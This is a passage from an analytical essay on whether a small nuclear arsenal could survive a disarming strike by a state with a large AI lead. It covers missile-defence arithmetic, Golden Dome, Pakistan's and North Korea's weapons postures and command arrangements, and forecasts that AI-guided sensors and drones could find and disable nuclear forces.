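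The last phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys only in the final ten seconds or so. Interceptors therefore have to be close to whatever they protect, and each site can cover only a city or a military base. The US Army's THAAD system works this way, but it is designed to stop shorter-range missiles. When the American Physical Society published its study, nobody had tested THAAD against an intercontinental warhead.

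### The American homeland system

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, at about $70 million each. An interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. Between 1999 and 2024 the system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests.

A real attack would be harder to stop than the test targets were. In every successful test, the testers chose a time when sunlight lit up the target against a dark background. When they used decoys, the decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile.

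In a real attack, the operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, four have a 96 percent chance of destroying the object. But 20 tests are a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 32 to 77 percent. Four interceptors would then have a 79 to 99.7 percent chance of destroying it.

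Decoys quickly use up the interceptors. If one warhead travels among ten objects that look alike, the defender can fire four interceptors at each. With 22 objects it can fire only two at each, and its chance of destroying the warhead falls to 80 percent. With 44 objects it can fire only one at each, and the chance falls to 55 percent. The Pentagon plans to add 21 new interceptors, each with several kill vehicles, around the end of the decade. These will let the defender hit more objects but won't help it identify the warhead.

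The Pentagon's testing office is more favourable, reporting in 2024 that the system, with all its planned sensors, had demonstrated the ability to defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, also disputed the first edition of the physicists' study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different attacks. The American Physical Society doubts that the system could stop ten missiles with good decoys, but accepts that it may provide some protection against one or a few missiles with simple decoys. An AI-leading state that had just destroyed most of a small arsenal would probably face the smaller, simpler attack.

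### Interceptors in orbit

Satellites can carry interceptors over any country, so the defender doesn't need a base near the launch site. But a satellite in low orbit soon moves out of range, and the defender needs enough of them for one always to be close. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many that would take. In one of their cases, four North Korean missiles leave from launch pads a few hundred metres apart and burn for 100 seconds. The interceptors fly at four kilometres a second, and the defender needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and release them. The calculation then runs roughly as follows:

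1. In the remaining 70 seconds, an interceptor can travel 280 kilometres, so it can cover a circle of about 246,000 square kilometres.
2. Satellites whose orbits reach as far north as North Korea are spread over about 348 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1,410 satellites to keep one in range.
4. Four missiles need four interceptors in range, so the total is just over 5,600.

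North Korea may not be able to build a missile that burns so quickly. Lair and colleagues chose it to show how much burn time matters. They also counted only one interceptor per missile, and firing two at each would double their total.

The American Physical Society made similar estimates for missiles that North Korea has already tested. It assumed that every interceptor works and that the system does not protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities.

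| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit if the defender fires automatically | Interceptors in orbit if it takes 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The satellites would also need constant replacement. A May 2026 report by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, describes a system of 7,800 satellites that could engage ten missiles at once. Each satellite would cost $22 million and fall out of orbit after about five years, so the United States would need to build about 30,000 over 20 years, for a total of $743 billion. Launches make up less than 5 percent of that, so cheaper rockets would barely reduce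 the total.

Cheaper interceptors would help the defender a great deal. Lair and colleagues deliberately assume a very low price of $1.3 million each. At that price, their 5,600 satellites would cost about $24 billion to build and launch, plus nearly $5 billion a year to maintain. If AI cut costs enough to build the 100,000 interceptors that pimpale forecasts, the defender could afford even the largest system in the table.

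### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks by any adversary, now called Golden Dome. Its first goals are more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the priority is to stop a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A small nuclear state could make the second kind of attack. The programme's first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing defences, and the second, due by 2035, will add new technologies. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

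CBO estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. The two estimates probably cover different systems, since the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its design. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at CSIS, pointed out that CBO admits it does not know what Golden Dome will cost (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

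Funding is the more immediate problem. Golden Dome had committed 90 percent of its money by August 2026, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the programme would probably end without more money. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune indicated that Congress was unlikely to approve the extra $18 billion Trump had requested.

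### Can a very small force overwhelm the defence?

A defender with thousands of interceptors in orbit has only a few near any one launch site. If four are in range and five missiles take off together, at least one gets through. An extra missile might cost the small state $20 million. If it is a Hwasong-18, the defender needs about 1,600 more satellites to match it, which would cost $35 billion at CBO's price.

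To overwhelm the interceptors, the missiles have to launch almost together, because new satellites move into range after about 200 seconds. Six trucks parked near each other could do this in peacetime, but one or two crews that survived a disarming strike, in different valleys and perhaps with no working radio, probably could not. CBO's system would keep about 20 interceptors in range, enough to fire ten at each of two missiles. A tiny force can make such a system expensive to build, but its survivors are unlikely to overwhelm one already in orbit. They would have to rely on faster-burning rockets, or on unarmed rockets that draw some interceptors away.

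A small territory helps the launching state against interceptors in orbit, because only the same few satellites are in range of its missiles. Widely separated launch sites in a large country would bring more satellites into range.

A small territory is a disadvantage against interceptors carried by ships and aircraft. The American Physical Society's pessimistic findings about sea-based interceptors depend on a launch site far from the sea and on North Korean defences that keep ships and drones 100 to 200 kilometres from the coast. A small coastal state might have no site that far inland. If the attacker had already destroyed the state's air defences, as Israel did in Iran, aircraft carrying interceptors could circle over the launch areas.

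### Interception in combat

Defences have done much better against shorter-range missiles in recent wars. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that the defenders intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the rest. In June 2025 Iran fired about 500, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute reports 50 to 60 identified impacts. In 2026, by Kasapoğlu's count, about 8 percent of more than 2,000 missiles got through.

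Large, concentrated attacks were harder to stop. In October 2024 Iran coordinated its launches so that Israeli crews had no time to reload, and aimed most of its missiles at the Nevatim air base. Thirty-two got through there, compared with four in April. In June 2025 Israeli attacks on launchers made Iran's salvos smaller, less organised and easier to stop. A disarming strike would help the attacker's defences in the same way. American forces used more than 150 THAAD interceptors in the 12 days of fighting that month, about a quarter of all they had bought since 2010, but a handful of missiles that survived a disarming strike would not use up the stock.

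The combat figures are a poor guide to how often a defence would stop intercontinental missiles. An intercontinental warhead travels at more than seven kilometres a second, over twice as fast as the missiles Iran fired. Many of the interceptors used against those missiles, including the Patriot and Israel's Arrow-2, hit their targets inside the atmosphere, where light decoys do not work. The American SM-3 and Israel's Arrow-3 intercept missiles in space, so their record is more relevant, but the published totals do not separate their results from those of the other interceptors. In a 2020 test, an SM-3 destroyed a target with intercontinental range, though under very favourable conditions.

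The wars with Iran proved that crews can hit fast missiles during a real attack, which the homeland system has never had to do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* therefore goes a little too far in saying that the results against Iran provide no evidence that Golden Dome will succeed. But the wars did not establish whether an interceptor can tell a warhead from good decoys in space.

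### Allied cities and overseas bases

A new nuclear state's first missiles may not be able to reach another continent, but they may be able to reach the attacker's allies and overseas bases. For those targets, the combat figures are the right comparison. If two missiles survive and each has a 10 percent chance of getting through, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one does.

The real chance could be higher for a close neighbour. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks that North Korea's short-range missiles may overwhelm THAAD and Patriot because they arrive so quickly and in such large numbers. In 2024 North Korea's army received 250 launchers, which can carry 1,000 of these missiles in total. If a state fires a few nuclear missiles among hundreds of conventional ones, the defender cannot tell which are which and has to try to stop them all.

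A threat to an ally can deter more than a threat to the attacker's own cities if the ally is less well defended. Suppose the attacker's leaders count the loss of one of their own cities as 100 and the loss of an ally's capital as 40. If their defences would stop 95 percent of missiles aimed at home but only 80 percent of those aimed at the ally, the expected damage from one missile is 5 at home and 8 abroad. These numbers are invented, and if the leaders valued the ally's capital at 20, the threat to the home city would deter more. An ally that expects its capital to be targeted may also refuse to let the attacker use its bases, or argue against the strike. A missile that hit an overseas base would kill the attacker's troops, which its leaders would care about whatever they thought of the ally.

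This kind of deterrence depends on geography. North Korea has South Korea, Japan and many American bases within range. A small state far from its opponent's allies and bases would have no such targets.

### Aircraft, cruise missiles and ships

A warhead can also travel by aircraft, cruise missile or ship, and interceptors that work in space cannot stop any of these. CBO doubted that a nationwide defence against cruise missiles was feasible, according to the Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile Defense Costs*. CBO also doubted that an enemy would choose cruise missiles for a large attack, but a small state might need only one missile.

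These methods are slow, however, which makes the weapons easier to stop once the defender is looking for them. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel, along with ballistic missiles. All the drones and cruise missiles failed or were shot down, though Iran had given advance warning. A ship may take weeks to arrive, and an AI-leading state could search for it the whole way. The small state might have to send the weapon before the war began, leaving it outside its leaders' direct control. If the weapon were discovered, that could provoke the attack it was supposed to deter.

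A state with ten warheads may therefore never use these methods. The possibility that it might still makes the attacker less certain that a first strike would succeed, because the attacker has to rule out a warhead on a ship or an aircraft as well as a seventh truck.

### How close to perfect must the defence be?

A single nuclear explosion over a large city could kill a million people, and the American Physical Society argues that a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect. How good the defence must be depends on how many missiles survive the first strike and how much risk the attacker will accept. The table uses two levels of risk from the earlier invented examples: 5 percent for an attacker that sees its rival as a nuisance, and 35 percent for one that fears a worse war later.

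| Missiles fired after the strike | Chance of stopping each one, to keep the risk at 5% | Chance of stopping each one, to keep the risk at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 65% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 81% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 96% |

In theory, four American interceptors would just meet the 95 percent standard against a single missile without decoys, and firing more would improve the odds. But extra interceptors don't help if they all share a flaw or home in on the same decoy. If the attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a shared failure, it can't expect more than a 90 percent chance of stopping even one missile, however many interceptors it fires.

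The table assumes that at least one missile has survived. If the attacker estimates before the strike that the chance of this is 40 percent, and that the missile would have a 10 percent chance of getting past its defences, the overall risk is 4 percent. A cautious attacker might therefore be willing to strike if it had a defence, even one that could not stop the whole arsenal. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* values missile defence partly because it gives leaders more time and more options in a crisis. A first strike could be one of those options for a state that leads in AI.

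Multiplying 40 percent by 10 percent gives the correct overall risk, 4 percent, only if the particular missile that survives has a 10 percent chance of getting through. A truck that has escaped years of surveillance probably has one of the best crews, and an attacker that could not find the truck may know nothing about the decoys on its missile. If that missile had a 30 percent chance of getting through, the overall risk would be 12 percent.

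## How Pakistan and North Korea protect their weapons

Pakistan and North Korea have both had to protect nuclear weapons from much stronger opponents. Pakistan faces India, which has a far larger economy and army and slightly more warheads, while North Korea faces the United States and South Korea. Both states passed ten warheads long ago, but like a newer nuclear state, they had to decide where to keep the warheads, when to move the trucks, and who may order a launch.

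### Pakistan's divided warheads

Pakistan apparently keeps its warheads in pieces, as well as apart from its missiles. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of the complex that develops the missiles, said in 2013 that a warhead's three or four parts are kept in three or four different places and assembled only "at the eleventh hour". Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) report his remark in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* but have little to check it against, because Pakistan has never disclosed even the size of its arsenal.

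Storing a warhead's parts separately means that a thief would get only part of a bomb, but it also gives an attacker more ways to disable the warhead. Suppose three sites each hold a different part, and each site has an 80 percent chance of surviving a first strike. There is a 49 percent chance that at least one site would be destroyed, leaving Pakistan with no complete warhead. If each site held complete warheads instead, the attacker would have to destroy all three, and the chance of that is less than 1 percent. Pakistan may well reduce the problem by keeping duplicate parts in many places.

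Pakistan carries its missiles on trucks, which it keeps at perhaps eight or nine garrisons. Four or five of these are near the Indian border and hold short-range missiles, while the rest are farther inland. Most of the missiles use solid fuel, but the older Ghauri uses liquid fuel and takes longer to prepare. Kristensen and colleagues can see launchers in commercial satellite pictures of some garrisons and of the factory near Fateh Jang that assembles the trucks. Indian intelligence presumably sees more, so the missiles need to leave the garrisons before an attack to be safe.

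Pakistan would also need warning of an attack to arm its aircraft with nuclear bombs. It is uncertain whether its F-16s have a nuclear role. If they do, the bombs for the F-16s at Sargodha are probably in a storage complex ten kilometres south of the air base. In a crisis, Pakistan could drive the bombs to the base or fly the aircraft to other bases near underground stores. It appears to be reinforcing the bunkers and adding tunnels at the complex.

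A single organisation, the Strategic Plans Division, manages nearly all of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, including budgets, storage, war planning and the movement of nuclear forces. It answers to the National Command Authority, a group of senior civilians and officers chaired by the prime minister.

### Missiles for the battlefield

Pakistan's Nasr missile has a range of only 70 kilometres, too short to reach important targets inside India. Pakistan built it to use against Indian troops who had crossed the border. General Khalid Kidwai, who used to run the nuclear programme, said in 2015 that Pakistan believed India wanted to attack within two to four days with eight or nine brigades, or 32,000 to 36,000 troops. Pakistan thought India expected such a limited attack not to provoke nuclear retaliation, and it built small nuclear weapons to make India doubt that. Kidwai said in 2024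 that Pakistan has no policy against using nuclear weapons first.

Short-range weapons make the arsenal harder to protect and control. A Nasr crew has to wait within 70 kilometres of its target, where Indian aircraft and artillery can reach it. If India can attack within days, Pakistan has to assemble the warheads and send them forward almost as soon as a crisis begins. The warheads then lose the protection of separate storage, and officers in battle have complete nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues report that American confidence in the security of Pakistan's weapons fell, particularly because of these missiles. The Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize Pakistan's weapons if the government lost control of them. Pakistan therefore has reason to hide its warheads from the United States as well as India.

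### The debate over Indian counterforce

In 2017 Vipin Narang, who had earlier compared the postures of the smaller nuclear powers, told a conference in Washington that India might strike before Pakistan did. According to War on the Rocks, he saw growing evidence that India might begin with a "comprehensive counterforce strike" against all of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, not just the Nasr batteries near the front. He drew on a book by Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser.

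Clary and Narang (2019), in *India’s Counterforce Temptations*, developed the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Militant groups based in Pakistan attack India, and Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons first if India responds with a large conventional attack.
2. India's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first but to retaliate massively if anyone uses them against it. If Pakistan fired one small weapon at Indian troops, massive retaliation would expose Indian cities to everything Pakistan had left.
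3. If India could destroy Pakistan's longer-range weapons at the start, it could punish Pakistan with conventional forces and worry much less about its cities.
4. India therefore has a reason to build forces that can find and destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons, whatever its official policy.

The evidence consists mostly of statements by retired officials and of the weapons India has bought or tested. A Belfer Center article also cites India's anti-satellite test in early 2019, which used a modified missile-defence interceptor and so demonstrated some ability to hit Pakistan's longer-range missiles in flight. None of this proves that India has decided to attempt a disarming strike. A companion brief, *India's New Nuclear Thinking* (Clary and Narang, 2019), says that India could expand its options without changing its doctrine.

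General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, called disarming first strikes between small nuclear powers "think-tank myths", according to the Stimson Center. He died in 1999, before India had most of its present satellites and accurate missiles, but simple arithmetic still supports his view. Pakistan has about 126 land-based launchers. If India had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 28 percent chance of destroying them all. Firing two warheads at each launcher would take 252 warheads, but India has about 190 and wants to keep some of them for China.

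India's chances would be much better if it caught the launchers in their eight or nine garrisons. Pakistan can prevent this by dispersing them early, so even a small chance that India could disarm it gives Pakistan a reason to move and assemble its weapons sooner. Pakistan's threat to fire first encourages India to prepare a disarming strike, and those preparations encourage Pakistan to get ready to fire.

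### What India did in 2019 and 2025

On 26 February 2019, after a suicide bombing by a Pakistan-based militant group, Indian aircraft attacked a suspected militant camp near Balakot. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 127* (2019) calls the strikes unprecedented. Pakistan launched its own air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot, whom it later returned. It also convened the National Command Authority, and a senior official told reporters that he hoped India knew what that meant. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that the two countries had come close to nuclear war.

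In May 2025 India went further and hit military bases. Kristensen and colleagues identified the bases from repair contracts that Pakistan advertised afterwards. The targets included Masroor, which houses some of the Mirage aircraft most likely to carry nuclear weapons, and the Sargodha complex, where the runway needed repairs. Local people also filmed an explosion in the nearby Kirana Hills, where tunnels may be for handling weapons. An Indian air marshal denied attacking the site and said the air force did not know what was there. Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion may have been unintentional, because both governments played it down.

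Pakistan's nuclear signals were fairly quiet. The country tested the Abdali, a nuclear-capable missile, on 3 May, before the main strikes. It reportedly convened the National Command Authority on 10 May, but the defence minister then told a television channel that the meeting had not happened.

India chose more important targets in 2025 than in 2019, but it did not send brigades across the border in either crisis. In 2025 it also took care to deny hitting a suspected weapons store. Kidwai claims that Pakistan's battlefield missiles have ruled out serious Indian military operations. He may be right about ground invasions, but India also had other reasons not to invade. Pakistan has a large army, other governments were pressing for a ceasefire, and India could use its own missiles to punish Pakistan without risking many soldiers.

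The crisis could have gone worse if Pakistan had been less sure of its weapons. A damaged runway grounds nuclear aircraft whether or not the attacker intends it to, so Pakistani commanders could not immediately tell whether India was punishing them or beginning to disarm them. They could risk waiting to find out because they had more than a hundred mobile launchers. A state with ten warheads, six trucks and two airfields might think waiting was too dangerous.

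### North Korea's tunnels, fuel and launchers

North Korea shelters its missiles in tunnels and has been replacing liquid fuel with solid fuel. It is also building many launchers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035. It has far more short-range missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. In February 2026 it held a ceremony to hand over many 600-millimetre rocket launchers. The Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* links the handover to the mass production of small nuclear warheads.

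Each measure solves one problem and creates another. Tunnels protect trucks from bombs and cameras, but an attacker that finds the entrances can block them, as Iran discovered. Solid fuel lets a crew fire sooner, but the government then has less time to recall a crew that leaves by mistake. More launchers make a disarming strike harder, but Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, then has to trust more crews.

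Dispersal makes the problem of trust worse. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) points out that launchers hiding in remote areas may lose contact with command. They would then survive the attack but be unable to retaliate unless someone other than Kim could order them to fire.

### South Korea's plans to strike first

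South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it plans to use conventional ones against North Korea's. Under a concept called Kill Chain, it would destroy North Korean missile launchers before they fired if it detected preparations for an attack. Under another, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would strike North Korea's leaders and their command posts. Missile defences are supposed to stop any missiles that are still launched.

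South Korea cannot disarm the North with these plans. North Korea has at least 350 launchers for the Hwasong-7 and for short-range missiles, and if South Korea destroyed 95 percent of them, at least 17 would remain. Kill Chain could still limit the damage, and the threat to kill Kim could deter him.

Solid fuel also gives Kill Chain less time to work. Suppose South Korea needs 30 minutes to notice a launcher, decide to attack and hit it. It could hit a liquid-fuelled missile that takes an hour to prepare in the open, but if a solid-fuelled one takes ten minutes, it would have to act on earlier signs, such as trucks leaving their tunnels. North Korea would also move its trucks out to protect them if it feared an attack, and doing so could provoke one.

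North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 has the same weakness. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the conditions for nuclear use, which include an actual or imminent attack on the nuclear command or important strategic targets. Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use* reports that Kim cited Kill Chain, South Korea's plan for preemptive strikes, as a sign that the situation was getting worse. North and South Korea therefore both plan to strike first if they believe the other is about to, and each has to judge this from preparations that might be defensive.

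### Why the United States has not attacked North Korea

In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. It negotiated instead, and North Korea agreed that October to freeze its plutonium production. 38 North attributes American restraint to the artillery that could devastate Seoul, and perhaps also to North Korea's chemical weapons. The threat of nuclear retaliation cannot have mattered much, because North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most and had not tested one.

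In 2017 North Korea tested its first two types of intercontinental missile and its most powerful nuclear device. President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and US officials discussed limited strikes. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said publicly that only his country could decide on military action in Korea. No strikes took place, and Trump met Kim in Singapore the following June. By then North Korea could probably have hit South Korea or Japan with nuclear weapons, though nobody outside the country knew whether its new missiles could deliver a working warhead to the United States.

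The table compares the possible reasons for restraint in 1994, in 2017 and today.

| | 1994 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Plutonium for one or two bombs, no tests | Six tests by September, new intercontinental missiles | About 60 warheads, roughly ten intercontinental missiles |
| **Artillery near Seoul** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Treaty allies** | China, and Russia until the treaty lapsed | China | China and Russia |
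| **American attack** | None | None | None |

The United States held back all three times, although North Korea had almost no nuclear capability the first time. Artillery and the fear of a wider war could therefore have been enough to deter an attack. But the United States also had more reason to attack as North Korea became able to threaten American cities, and the same artillery might not have restrained a more frightened president.

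Lim Jae-cheon, a Korea University professor quoted in *이란 공격 지켜본 김정은, 무슨 생각 하고 있을까?* (설, 2026), thinks a war remains unlikely for several reasons. South Korea and Japan would likely suffer because North Korea has nuclear weapons, the South Korean government would probably object, and Russia and China would probably help North Korea. Only the first reason depends on nuclear weapons, and South Korea would suffer badly in a war even if North Korea had none.

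Trump has suggested that the arsenal affects how he treats Kim. In August 2026 he said that their good relationship was "a good thing" because North Korea had nuclear warheads, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). He added that the United States could not allow Iran to have even one warhead. The remark was offhand, but it is more direct evidence than anyone has for 1994 or 2017.

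### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always work when the leader orders their use and never otherwise. Many measures that help with one of these goals make the other harder to meet. Letting crews fire on their own authority, for instance, makes both retaliation and an unwanted launch more likely.

Nuclear weapons must always work when leaders order their use and never be used otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. In *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), he argued that new nuclear states would handle it badly. A vulnerable arsenal pushes leaders to let officers fire before the weapons are lost, but leaders who fear a coup want weapons that nobody else can use. A new nuclear state may face both pressures at once, without the electronic locks and secure communications that the superpowers developed over decades.

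Jordan Seng replied in *Less Is More* (1997) that small forces can be simpler to control. A state with a few weapons needs only a few crews, so its leader can choose every commander personally and give orders directly. If the state hides its weapons well, it does not need to fire quickly, so its leader has less reason to let anyone else decide whether to fire.

Seng's argument works well for six missile trucks in peacetime. It works less well in a crisis, because an attacker can break a short chain of command by killing one person. Small size also didn't help China much during the Cultural Revolution, when the missile force's first commander did not know he had been appointed. Pakistan's record is better, and there has been no known unauthorised launch there or anywhere else. But Pakistan has probably never had to send assembled warheads into the field during a war, which is when Feaver would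 expect trouble.

Letting missile crews fire without the leader's order makes retaliation more likely, but it also raises the risk of a launch by mistake. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that one missile survives a first strike, and a 50 percent chance that the attacker kills the leader before he can order retaliation. The chance of retaliation is 20 percent if only the leader can give the order, and 40 percent if the crews can fire without him. But if each of six crews has a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake during the crisis, there is nearly a 6 percent chance that at least one does. If the leader thinks an attack is only 5 percent likely, a mistaken launch is the greater risk.

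### What happens if Kim is killed

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes five ways North Korea could pass on the authority to launch, each with serious drawbacks.

| Arrangement | Who could launch without Kim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carrying out an order he prepared earlier | Little flexibility, and enemies have a strong reason to target Kim |
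| Devolution | A successor he has named | The successor might become a rival, or decide not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders, but only after Kim has decided to use nuclear weapons | Kim might decide too late, or too early out of fear |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders who lose contact with him | Mistaken or accidental launch |
| Hybrid | Selected units with short-range weapons | The same risk of a mistake, limited to those units |

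North Korea's 2022 law comes closest to the automatic arrangement. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* describes this as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike by showing that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. People would still be involved, because the law also creates a command organisation, appointed by Kim, to help carry out his decisions. 38 North thinks its members would probably send out an order prepared in advance without reconsidering it.

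North Korea also revised its constitution in 2026. Article 89, as quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority" to the nuclear command organisation. Some reports, including IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un*, said the revision added a requirement to launch automatically if Kim is killed, but that requirement comes from the 2022 law.

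The institute notes that North Korea had never mentioned delegation before and thinks the country may be moving towards a less centralised command. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article probably just publicises wartime plans that have existed for years. The second reading seems more likely, because Kim has replaced his senior officers unusually often and has shown little trust in them. Either way, the article permits him to delegate but does not show that he has.

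A threat of automatic retaliation can work even if it is partly a bluff, because an attacker has no safe way to test it. But the conditions for retaliating are vague. Bombs that cut a communications cable during a conventional war could count as putting the command system "in danger", and so might a cyberattack. Officers in a bunker with no working telephone would have to decide whether Kim was dead or merely out of contact. If the order went out, there might be nobody with the authority to stop the war.

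### What Pyongyang may have learned from Iran

Most accounts of what North Korea learned from the 2026 war are inferences by outside analysts. The most obvious lesson is that having nuclear weapons protects a state better than being close to having them. 38 North suggests several others that concern the survival of the force:

- **Shelters:** North Korea may spread its launchers over many small bunkers, unlike Iran's large "missile cities", and add decoys.
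- **Air defence:** North Korea should expect to lose control of its airspace, and may attack enemy air bases instead of trying to shoot aircraft down.
- **Missile defence:** It may fire ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones together, and aim at the radars and interceptors first.
- **Warning:** The United States spent about a month assembling its forces before attacking Iran. North Korea may treat any similar build-up, even for an exercise, as the start of an attack.

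More bunkers and decoys would mainly cost money. Attacking air bases and responding to build-ups of American forces are more dangerous, because both work best if North Korea acts before those forces are ready.

The Iran war offers mixed evidence on decapitation. On the first day, American forces hit about 1,000 targets and Israeli aircraft flew 700 sorties. The attackers had exceptionally good intelligence about where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, but the government survived. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, doubts that intelligence on North Korea's leaders will ever be as good, so he questions the American threat to end Kim's rule if he uses nuclear weapons.

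But Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders. It let regional commanders fight on their own, and its clergy, Revolutionary Guard and regular army had separate organisations. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* argues that North Korea has no such alternatives to Kim. An attacker might therefore hope that killing him would achieve what killing Khamenei did not, which gives Kim more reason to fear an attempt.

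### Why fear of losing the weapons favours early use

The same institute warns that the war may make Kim more willing to use nuclear weapons early. A leader who expects to lose his weapons in the next hour may prefer to fire them now, a pressure strategists call "use or lose".

Fear of losing the weapons is not a sufficient reason to fire, though, because firing would almost certainly bring devastating retaliation. A leader who wants to survive would fire first only if that gave him a better chance than waiting. Let *s* be his chance of surviving if he fires first, *r* his chance if he waits and the enemy attacks, and *x* the probability that the enemy is really about to attack. If no attack comes, he survives. Firing first then makes sense only if

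*s* > 1 − *x*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a leader thinks that a few nuclear explosions on air bases would shock the enemy into stopping, and so gives himself a 20 percent chance of surviving if he fires first. If he would have no chance of surviving an attack after waiting, he should fire once he is more than 80 percent sure that one is coming. If he would have a 10 percent chance, that threshold rises to 89 percent. If he would have a 25 percent chance, he should wait even if he is certain of an attack.

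A force that can survive an attack makes early use less tempting, because its leader can still threaten retaliation after an attack and bargain for his life. Pakistan's dispersed launchers probably had this effect in May 2025. North Korea's growing number of launchers should have the same effect, but they don't help Kim if the enemy's main aim is to kill him.

The Iran war could change Kim's estimates in either direction. Iran's government outlasted months of bombing, which suggests that a state can wait and survive. But the attackers also killed Iran's leader in the first strikes, and Kim, whose rule is highly personal, may take little comfort in his state surviving without him. A small nuclear state could reduce the pressure to fire early by permanently hiding a few weapons and ordering their crews to fire only after a confirmed nuclear explosion on its territory. That would reduce the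 risk of a mistaken launch, but the state would have no automatic response to a disarming strike that used only conventional weapons.

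## What a large lead in AI would change

The United States and Israel used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, yet they still don't know the size of Iran's missile stock to within a thousand missiles. A state with a much larger lead in AI might do better. No state has such a lead yet, so everything written about its effects is a forecast or an argument that depends on assumptions about how capable AI will become and how quickly rivals will respond. Most of these writers have the United States, Russia and China in mind, and some of their arguments change a good deal when the target has ten warheads, six missile trucks and two airfields.

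### The case that AI could break deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case in 2024 that a large lead in AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarises his claim that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. This assumes both that AI will become that capable and that some country could build so many drones. If he is right, a small state would have the least chance of protecting its weapons. One billion drones spread over a country of 100,000 square kilometres would be 10,000 per square kilometre, enough to look inside every barn. But they would still have to get into sealed tunnels, and the first swarm to cross the border would warn the missile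 crews.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers drones that set off small explosions to jam missile launch mechanisms. It argues that they probably could not disable a whole arsenal and might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. That objection assumes a large arsenal. If the drones disabled 95 percent of 600 warheads, about 30 would remain. If the arsenal had only ten warheads, and the drones had an independent 95 percent chance of disabling each one, they would have about a 60 percent chance of disabling all ten.

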